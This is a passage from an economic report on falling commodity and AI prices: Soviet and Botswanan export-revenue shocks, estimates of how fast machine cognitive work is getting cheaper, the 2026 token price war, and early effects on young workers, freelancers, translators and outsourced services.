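Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Indonesia went through the same shock and relied on oil at least as heavily for their exports, yet in all three the same family, party or ruler still governed in 1990. Even after the fall, oil cost more in real terms than it had before 1973, when the Soviet state had seemed stable. By the 1980s, however, the Soviet government had become used to spending the extra revenue.

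Much of the damage to Soviet finances came from domestic policy. Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, which began before the oil price fell, cost the treasury a large part of its income from vodka. The budget deficit rose from roughly 2 per cent of national income in 1985 to 9 per cent in 1988. A new law let state enterprises raise wages while shop prices stayed fixed, so people had more money and found less to buy. In *Collapse* (2021), the historian Vladislav Zubok puts most of the blame on Gorbachev's reforms.

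Elections in 1990 also gave the Soviet republics their own parliaments, and in 1991 several republics, including Russia, withheld taxes from the central government. The oil price had recovered somewhat by then. Cheap oil probably made the crisis come sooner and left Gorbachev fewer ways to resolve it, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states when other oil exporters only became poorer.

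### Botswana and laboratory-grown diamonds

Botswana is a recent case, and a closer parallel to Chile because it involved a synthetic substitute. The country was the world's largest diamond producer by value, and rough stones had supplied about a third of its budget revenue, according to Your Botswana's *Diamond slump spurs Botswana to propose raising income taxes*. Factories can now grow diamonds that are chemically the same as mined ones, and jewellers sell them for much less.

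The IMF's *Botswana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) attributes the abrupt fall in demand for natural diamonds in 2023–24 to weak demand from China, spending on other luxuries and competition from artificial diamonds. Mines at first cut output too little, so unsold stocks reached record levels. The table uses the IMF's figures, which, apart from growth, are percentages of GDP for fiscal years starting in April.

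| Year | Economic growth | Mineral revenue | Budget balance | Government debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.5% | 13.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| 2023 | 3.2% | 6.7 | −4.3 | 22.5 |
| 2024 | −3.0% | 1.9 | −7.1 | 33.1 |

Botswana had saved much of its diamond income but spent most of the savings before the slump. Daily News' *Botswana faces rising debt risks and reserve pressures* (2026) reports that the government's main savings account peaked at 37.2 billion pula in 2014 and had dropped to 2.9 billion by early 2026. The government therefore had to borrow almost as soon as the slump began.

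In October 2024 the Botswana Democratic Party lost power for the first time since independence in 1966. Its share of the vote fell from 53 per cent in 2019 to about 30 per cent, and its seats from 38 to 4. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded quickly, and the Umbrella for Democratic Change, an opposition coalition, took over peacefully.

The timing suggests that the diamond slump contributed to the ruling party's defeat. Mineral revenue had already halved in the year before the election, and the economy was shrinking. But unemployment, at 27.6 per cent in early 2024, was an old problem. Voters also complained about corruption, and a feud between Masisi and his predecessor, Ian Khama, had split the party's support. The electoral system turned a heavy loss of votes into a near-total loss of seats. The party might well have lost without the diamond slump, though probably not so badly.

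The new government had promised higher wages and pensions, but the budget it inherited could not cover them. In September 2024 the IMF (2024) still expected growth to average 5 per cent over the next two years, but the economy shrank again in 2025, by 0.4 per cent according to BusinessDay (2026). The IMF had overestimated the recovery, as Chilean officials did in 1919.

Botswana partly recovered in 2026. *Botswana raises growth forecast as diamond market recovers* (Masendu, 2026) reports that American sales of natural diamonds rose by 5 to 6 per cent and that the government raised its growth forecast for the year from 3.1 to 3.8 per cent. In September the finance ministry cut its deficit forecast from 8.9 to 3.1 per cent of GDP. *Botswana sharply reduces budget deficit forecast on revenue boost from central bank* (Reuters, 2026) attributes much of that improvement to unexpectedly high revenue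 from the central bank, along with spending controls. In November, *Botswana* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that debt was heading for 45 per cent of GDP and that unemployment was about 27.3 per cent. If that unemployment figure is comparable with the earlier one, the slump hurt the treasury far more than employment, as one would expect of an industry with few workers.

### War, protest, loss of office and changes of policy

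The evidence links falling farm prices to a slightly higher risk of civil war in poorer countries. Falling oil prices seem, if anything, to reduce fighting in the places that produce oil.

The evidence on protest is thinner. The International Growth Centre's *Food fights* reports that in Africa higher food prices reduce large-scale conflict in farming areas but increase it in cities, where people buy their food. If so, a collapse in food prices should reduce conflict in cities and increase it in farming areas, where producers lose income.

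Ibáñez and the Botswana Democratic Party both lost office after a collapse in export income, but people remember such cases because the government fell. Bazzi and Blattman's tests give no reason to expect coups in particular. A link between price collapses and election defeats or resignations is plausible, but these studies don't show how large it is.

Policy changes are much easier to connect to lost revenue, because a government that loses revenue worth a tenth of GDP has to borrow, raise taxes or spend less. Botswana did all three. In his *2026 Budget Speech*, finance minister Ndaba Gaolathe reported that monthly spending through government purchase orders had dropped by 49 per cent after his ministry took control of them, and that the government had suspended 132 building projects at the planning stage. The government also proposed higher income taxes. Chile similarly brought back an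 income tax in 1924, while its nitrate revenue was shrinking.

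## The falling price of machine cognitive work

Machine cognitive work, like light, keeps changing as a product, and it has three prices. AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than the average word. A buyer may care more about the price of a fixed level of performance, such as a given test score, whichever model produces it. An employer ultimately needs a finished and checked task, and the price of that includes failed attempts and the checker's time.

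Suppose a new model costs $2 per million tokens, twice the old model's price, but answers a question with a tenth of the tokens. Each answer then costs 80 per cent less. But if someone paid $60 an hour still spends ten minutes checking each answer, the checking costs $10 and the finished task is hardly any cheaper.

### The price of a fixed test score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which leaves about 8 per cent of the original price after a year, a 13-fold fall. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold on the games.

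Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on it for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so they may mean that model.

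Prices fall by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reaches a given score. Two years later they are falling by 32 per cent a quarter, which is still nearly fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. A rate well below 13-fold a year is therefore more suitable for projecting the price of something AI could already do in 2024.

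They also calculate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. The ratios compare yearly rates of decline on a logarithmic scale. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a fall of 13 per cent a year, compared with 92 per cent for AI. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the detailed AI data begin only in 2023, while the electricity series ends in 1973. It would be fairer to compare AI with the three years in which each of the other technologies fell fastest in price. The cost of AI has also fallen unevenly. The cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

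### Why estimates differ

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics exam. The estimate for a programming test was 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 observations and is compatible with no fall.

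They also estimated how much of the fall came from cheaper chips, better algorithms and competition. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so sellers can't charge much above cost for them. On these models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance became about 30 per cent cheaper a year, a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 for better algorithms. The gap between 4.6 and 5.3 is roughly the effect of competition on the profit margins of the other models.

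*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index of the kind national statisticians use from posted prices between January 2025 and July 2026. The price of a token from the same model fell by only 7 per cent a year, but the fall was about 40 per cent after adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale. New models were priced close to the worse models they replaced, and an index that follows existing models leaves out this improvement, just as candle prices leave out the arrival of gas lighting.

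| Source | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token from the same model | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu | A token, adjusted for capability | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a score | Since 2023 | 92% |

Much of the difference comes from which models are included. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that no cost-conscious buyer would choose, the price decline on GPQA Diamond slowed from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold a year. The level of performance matters even more. In their data, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest score band and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

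A price per token also misses changes in how many tokens an answer takes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that on FrontierMath, a model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to get about 27 per cent of the problems right, while another needed 5 million in December for the same score. The cost fell threefold, although the newer model's price per token was higher. Price per token can also overstate the fall in cost, because models that reason at length before answering use many extra tokens. Epoch's earlier estimate ignored this, which is one reason it ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

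All these estimates rely on benchmarks, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. Zhu looked for tests on which newer models did suspiciously well and found six among the nine that could be examined. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 40 to 29 per cent, and the margin of error now includes no fall at all. Epoch also concedes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in use.

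Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are subsidizing part of the fall in price. This can't explain most of the fall. If companies sold at cost two years ago and now charge half of what the work costs them, a price that fell 13-fold a year has fallen 169-fold, while the cost has fallen 85-fold, or about 9-fold a year. Companies that only run open-weight models for others have less reason to sell at a loss, and prices for those models also fell quickly.

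### The price of a finished task

There is no good evidence yet on the price of finished, checked work. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task and could not establish any decline. The estimate covered few models and applied token counts from summer 2026 to all earlier months, so it doesn't contradict Epoch's results.

The need for human checking probably limits how far the price of finished work can fall. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. As long as that is so, a person has to review and repair the work, and that person's wage doesn't fall 13-fold a year. Cheaper flour has a similarly limited effect on the price of bread, because flour is only part of the cost of a loaf.

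Buyers who always want the best model have seen their costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each improvement took larger models and longer reasoning.

### What businesses paid in 2026

Average prices paid by businesses fell steeply in 2026. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a daily average across many providers, fell by 54 per cent from its peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below a dollar in October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Ramp, which handles cards and bill payments for American businesses, tracks what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its index was down 48 per cent from a February peak of $1.22. In November, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian (2026), reported a further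 drop of 21 per cent in a month.

Some of the fall in prices came from a price war. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and that Anthropic announced cuts in August. Between 1 August and early September, the average price businesses paid fell by 38 per cent at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and by 22 per cent at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Customers can switch providers easily, and Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can lead them to move billions of dollars of spending from one provider to another within a month.

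Buyers also moved to cheaper models. The most capable models' share of use on Ramp fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September, and companies began setting mid-priced models as the default for their staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the same shift. If a firm moves half its tokens from a $2 model to a 50-cent one, its average price falls by 37.5 per cent even if no seller cuts prices. AI agents, which work through long series of steps, also lower the average price because they reread a lot of saved text, for which sellers charge up to 90 per cent less.

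Phillips also attributes part of the fall to open-weight models. Their use can't explain much of the fall on Ramp, where only 3.6 per cent of businesses used open-weight or Chinese models, but the threat of losing customers to them may have helped force the price cuts.

### More tokens for about the same money

As tokens got cheaper, businesses used many more of them, but their AI spending in Ramp's data barely grew in August and September. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, puts growth over the two months at 1.5 per cent, after 42 per cent in July. Spending rose by another 1.65 per cent in October. The newest figures cover a different set of buyers. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that token use rose by 79 per cent from October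 to November, while the average price fell by 39 per cent. Spending therefore rose by 8 per cent, after rising by 40 per cent the month before.

The elasticity formula gives about 1.2 for the November figures and about 1.1 for Ramp's October figures. Both are close to Demirer and colleagues' short-run estimate.

Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, calculates an elasticity of 4.3 from Ramp's data over a longer period by comparing an 11.1-fold rise in use with a 43 per cent fall in price. But he also reports that spending rose 4.7-fold, which implies a price fall of 58 per cent and an elasticity of 2.8. Even 2.8 overstates how strongly buyers respond to price, because models improved greatly and more firms adopted them, so use would have grown at unchanged prices.

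The monthly figures have the opposite weakness, since they cover too short a time for most new uses to appear. And when customers switch to a cheaper model, the lower average price is partly a result of their decisions, not a cause of them. We can't tell from any of these numbers whether demand for machine cognitive work will keep growing as demand for light did in the nineteenth century.

Ramp's customers aren't typical of all buyers either. Tunguz notes that card data miss direct contracts and cloud marketplaces, and that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these channels. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But the slowdown seems real, since SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that growth in Anthropic's own dollar revenue stalled in the third quarter.

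So far, a few firms do most of the spending, and most of it is on engineering. By Kharazian's figures, 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from firms on Ramp. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee a month, while the median firm overall spends $16.32. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but their spending has fallen since the summer. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Low prices may be opening up new uses there, as Dupuit's example of stone would suggest, though answering customers' questions mostly needs cheap models.

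### Chips, memory and power

While the price of tokens fell, the price of renting AI chips rose. Tunguz reports that rents at specialist data-centre companies went up by 48 per cent in a year. One of them, CoreWeave, charged 30 to 50 per cent more when leases came up for renewal. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that the short-term rent for Nvidia's B200 chip was 28 per cent higher in November than in May. The price of two-year contracts had risen by only 14 per cent, so buyers and sellers may expect the shortage to ease.

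The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November. In the last week of that month, the implied rental price of the B200 rose 4.7 per cent to $9.52 an hour, while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7 per cent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

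Chips complement AI models, as handloom weaving complemented cheap yarn, and chipmakers have earned large economic rents. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, so Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit.

Other complements are scarce too. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, so phone buyers pay for part of the AI boom. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that delays in connecting to the electricity grid are also holding back new data centres.

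### AI companies and their lenders

In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) concludes from these opposite movements that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing. The two prices alone can't prove this, because chips are rented by the hour and a chip can produce more tokens an hour than before. If rents rise by 48 per cent and token prices halve, each chip has to produce about three times as many tokens to keep the seller's margin the same. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year suggests that this is possible, but only just. Tunguz thinks that efficiency has so far improved faster than rents have risen. Even so, any profit on tokens has to cover the cost of developing the next model and AI companies' long contracts for computing power.

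Cloud companies have made even larger commitments. Phillips cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest American ones will invest $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. They have other businesses that can absorb losses, unlike the specialist firms that borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants. Roytburg reports a Morgan Stanley warning that up to $300 billion of the specialist firms' bonds could be vulnerable if token prices are too low.

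Debt makes these firms sensitive to small changes in rent. Suppose an owner collects $100 million a year in rent, spends $30 million on power and staff, and owes lenders $50 million, which leaves $20 million. If rents drop by a quarter, the owner is $5 million short, even though the data centre still earns $45 million more than it costs to run.

The main index of American chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Falling token prices were one of several reasons, along with rising borrowing costs and political opposition to data centres.

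Losses for shareholders and lenders wouldn't necessarily make machine cognitive work expensive again. Whoever owns a finished data centre after a default can sell its computing power at any price above running costs, as Germany's nitrogen producers could with their output after the First World War. But investors would probably build fewer new data centres, which would slow the fall in prices and keep the best models expensive for longer.

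## Effects so far on people who sell cognitive work

Cheap machine cognitive work can hurt people who sell the same work by reducing how many of them employers need or how much clients pay for each piece. Companies rarely cut salaries, so the effect on employees should appear first in hiring. Freelancers agree on a new price for almost every job, so their pay can fall within weeks.

### Young employees in exposed occupations

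The most detailed evidence on employees comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It compares occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

Their main measure starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 rated every task. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would need extra software built around the model. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which count fully and four half, scores 0.6. Jobs that AI could replace and jobs that it would make more productive can both score high.

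Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

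The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the lost openings, as it did for the young women who could no longer become telephone operators. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds still fell by 2 per cent, while that of every older group rose.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed whole tasks to Claude. Employment was flat or rising where users mainly wanted help with their own work, and for workers over 40 this kind of use had a slight positive link with job growth.

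Pay was affected much less. Base salaries changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) cites British research in which the extra pay for AI-exposed tasks fell by 12 per cent between 2017 and 2024, but most of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

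The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs also make firms hire less. In a critique published by the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that the AI explanation of the youth gap is flawed and offer interest rates as an alternative. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how easily people can do them from home and in how many graduates work in them.

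Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in that respect. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than for those in the least exposed fifth.

| Factors taken into account | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
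| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of graduates | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates seem to matter little here, but the measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of rates on office work. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used US government records and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to interest-rate shocks. Tucker also found that hiring of young workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out.

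Studies conflict on whether remote work explains the apparent effect of AI on young workers' jobs. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries. They found that the effect of AI largely disappears once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and still found an effect. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and job advertisements. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation.

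Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Accounting for it halves the shortfall, and with all three factors included the estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. But AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so an occupation's share of graduates may partly measure its exposure to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare.

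A more serious doubt is that ADP's sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2 points in a large national survey, where it could also have been zero.

Part of the decline was also a reversal of the pandemic hiring boom in exposed occupations. But that reversal was complete by late 2022, and the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards, including after interest rates began to fall. AI probably caused some of the gap, but 19 per cent is likely too high an estimate of its effect on young Americans in general.

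### Canada and France

Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Employers hired fewer young people even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy. Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* notes one exception, a large decline in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding.

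The Bank of Canada nevertheless found a pattern like the American one. Unemployed people found it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while people in both groups of occupations still lost or left their jobs at about the same rate. Both findings can be true if the slowdown hurt everyone looking for work and AI made matters somewhat worse in a few fields.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Permanent contracts are expensive to end in France, so employers who are unsure how much work AI will take over have a reason to avoid offering new ones.

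In a separate Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The firms also expected to become more productive without significantly lowering their prices. If they are right, their customers will have no reason to buy more, and demand won't grow in the way that protected jobs in cotton mills.

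### Freelance writers and programmers

Freelancers were affected sooner. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million job postings on a large freelancing platform from January 2021 to September 2023. The study sorted the skills that clients asked for into 116 groups and, with help from GPT-4o, classed 12 as work that a language model could replace, 59 as work it could assist and 45 as unaffected.

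After ChatGPT's release, postings for replaceable work fell by 7 per cent. Postings for unaffected work rose over the same period, so postings for replaceable work fell by 25 per cent relative to them. Most of this relative loss was growth that replaceable work missed. Nearly all of the loss was in jobs lasting less than three weeks. The steepest relative fall, 59 per cent, was for writing the "About Us" pages of websites.

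Freelance postings for machine-learning work rose by 24 per cent relative to unaffected work, and those for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. But clients looked for fewer beginners in the kinds of work that AI could assist. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI may have made clients' own junior staff productive enough to do without freelance beginners.

The results for programmers depend on the kind of work they do. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. Demand for easily automated work, including writing and some coding, fell by 21 per cent relative to manual work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) puts the fall for image creation at 17 per cent. Both platform studies end in 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now, so their estimates may well be too low for 2026.

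### Fewer jobs or lower pay

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Earnings per job must therefore have dropped by roughly 3 per cent, so lower pay per job reduced their income slightly more than the loss of jobs did. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest.

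Average pay per job can rise even while freelancers as a group earn less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that the jobs remaining in exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid. For example, clients who buy ten short texts at $50 and two reports at $500 pay an average of $125 per job. If they then produce eight of the texts with AI and prices stay the same, the average rises to $275, but their total spending on freelancers falls from $1,500 to $1,100.

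*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes how saving time can lead to lower pay per job. Most of the freelancers used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market. They gained from working faster only until clients started using the same tools and basing prices on the shorter time. If a job that took ten hours at $8 an hour now takes four, a client who knows this may offer $32 instead of $80. The freelancer still earns $8 an hour but needs two and a half times as many jobs to earn the same income. Thirty interviews can't establish how often this happens.

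### Translators since 2010

Machine translation became cheap and popular about a decade before ChatGPT, so the longest record of effects is for translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States that differed in how much people used Google Translate after it became an app in 2010. Translator employment fared worse where more people used it. The result also held in a test designed to rule out other local causes.

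Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The translation industry grew during those years as customers bought more translation, but machines did much of the additional work.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* shows that American translators' earnings, relative to the average for the whole economy, peaked around 2010 and then declined. The number of translators almost stopped growing at about the same time, and more recently it has fallen. Employment therefore began to shrink more than ten years after relative pay did, which made it a late sign that machine translation was hurting translators.

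Many translators now correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (Hult, 2026) relays a Boing Boing item that puts the rate for this editing at 50 to 70 per cent of the old one. The item also gives prices of 5 to 15 cents a word for editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation, which works out to a third to a half, so neither range is very reliable. A lower rate per word needn't mean lower pay per hour. At 60 per cent of the old rate, a translator earns more per hour if editing takes half as long as translating did, provided she can find enough text to fill the day.

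### India's IT services and the Philippines' call centres

India exported $224 billion of technology services in the year to March 2025, according to its industry association Nasscom. That was more than a quarter of India's exports of goods and services. The industry employed 5.8 million people and added 126,000 that year, compared with 450,000 in the year to March 2022. AI can't explain most of this slowdown. Hiring was weakest in the year to March 2024, when clients were cutting back after a pandemic boom and companies added only 60,000 people.

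In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its workforce. Most were in middle and senior grades, whereas the American losses were among beginners. The chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason, though a company that sells AI services might be reluctant to name AI as the cause.

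In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourced office work earned $38 billion in 2024, equal to roughly a third of the country's total exports, and employed 1.82 million people. Revenue and employment had both grown by about 7 per cent in a year. If AI had been replacing many call-centre workers, revenue should have grown faster than employment. The industry association expected slower growth in 2025, to about $40 billion and 1.9 million workers.

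These figures are too early to show much. The businesses that Ramp tracks began spending heavily on AI for customer service only after June 2026. If that spending replaces outsourced calls, the effect would appear only in later figures, as clients renew or drop their contracts.

### Labour's share of American income

Pay and benefits for employees made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is all the income that people and companies earn from production in the country, including profits and rents. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first full year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

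The missing young workers can explain only a little of the decline. In ADP's sample, people aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of all jobs, and 57 per cent of those were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A shortfall of 21 per cent of those jobs is about 1.2 per cent of total employment. Even if the missing workers would have earned average pay and none found other work, their lost wages would lower labour's share by about 0.6 percentage points. The true effect must be smaller, since young people earn less than average and many found other jobs.

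Labour's share of national income had also been declining since about 2000, long before ChatGPT. Higher tariffs reduce it too, because tariff revenue counts towards national income.

The AI boom can lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion in a single quarter equals about 0.8 per cent of the roughly $8 trillion in American income for that quarter, although some of Nvidia's profit comes from sales abroad. Data centres have a similar effect because their chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and gross domestic income includes the money that owners set aside to replace them.

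The figure also covers only employees, so it excludes most freelancers. If a self-employed translator loses half her income, employees' pay stays the same and total income falls, so labour's measured share rises very slightly.

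## Which historical patterns carry over to machine cognitive work

Six patterns recur across the collapses in the price of yarn, light, grain, nitrate, pulling power and calculation. Each depended on a particular condition that AI may or may not meet.

| Pattern | Condition | Verdict for machine cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Users gain most | Sellers compete and copy each other | Likely |
| Sellers of substitutes lose | The machine does the same work, and their skill earns less elsewhere | Likely |
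| Complements gain | The complement stays scarce and hard to automate | Likely at first, unlikely to last if the complement is also office work |
| Demand growth offsets job losses | Buyers respond strongly to price, and people still do part of the work | Uncertain |
| People escape by moving to other work | Other work is growing, and they can reach it and do it | Uncertain, and harder than in most earlier cases |
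| Rent moves to whatever remains scarce | Something necessary stays in short supply | Likely, but it is unclear who will collect it |

### Users and the sellers of substitutes

Inventors have usually kept only a few per cent of what their inventions saved, and AI companies face the same pressure from rivals. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the work that today's models can do to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. They assume that the computing cost of a fixed task will keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. The trend is recent and may not last ten years, but users would gain even if it stopped much sooner.

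Users gain less where they compete with each other. If two companies in a lawsuit both buy ten times as much analysis, neither is more likely to win. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar in cyber-defence, where cheap AI leads both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. Households benefit only if businesses pass on their savings, and the French firms surveyed by the Banque de France did not expect to lower their prices much.

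People who sell substitutes for machine work lose out, as freelance writers and translators already have. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the next losers will be people whose results are easy to measure, however long they trained. Complicated tax calculations have right answers, so a company can test a machine on thousands of them. The pay for such work then drifts towards the cost of the computing that replaces it. This argument fits what AI has done best so far. But many jobs mix measurable tasks with others, and a person whose job is half measurable may end up with more time for the other half.

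### Complements and the cost of checking

For office workers, the closest equivalent to handloom weaving during its boom is probably checking what AI produces. Catalini and colleagues base their theory on the idea that the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time.

Suppose a company pays an analyst $500 to write a market report. A machine can now draft it for $50, and that price falls tenfold every year. Somebody still has to spend $100 worth of time checking each draft.

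| | Machine | Human time | Price of a checked report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst writes it | – | $500 | $500 |
| Machine drafts it, first year | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| Second year | $5 | $100 | $105 |
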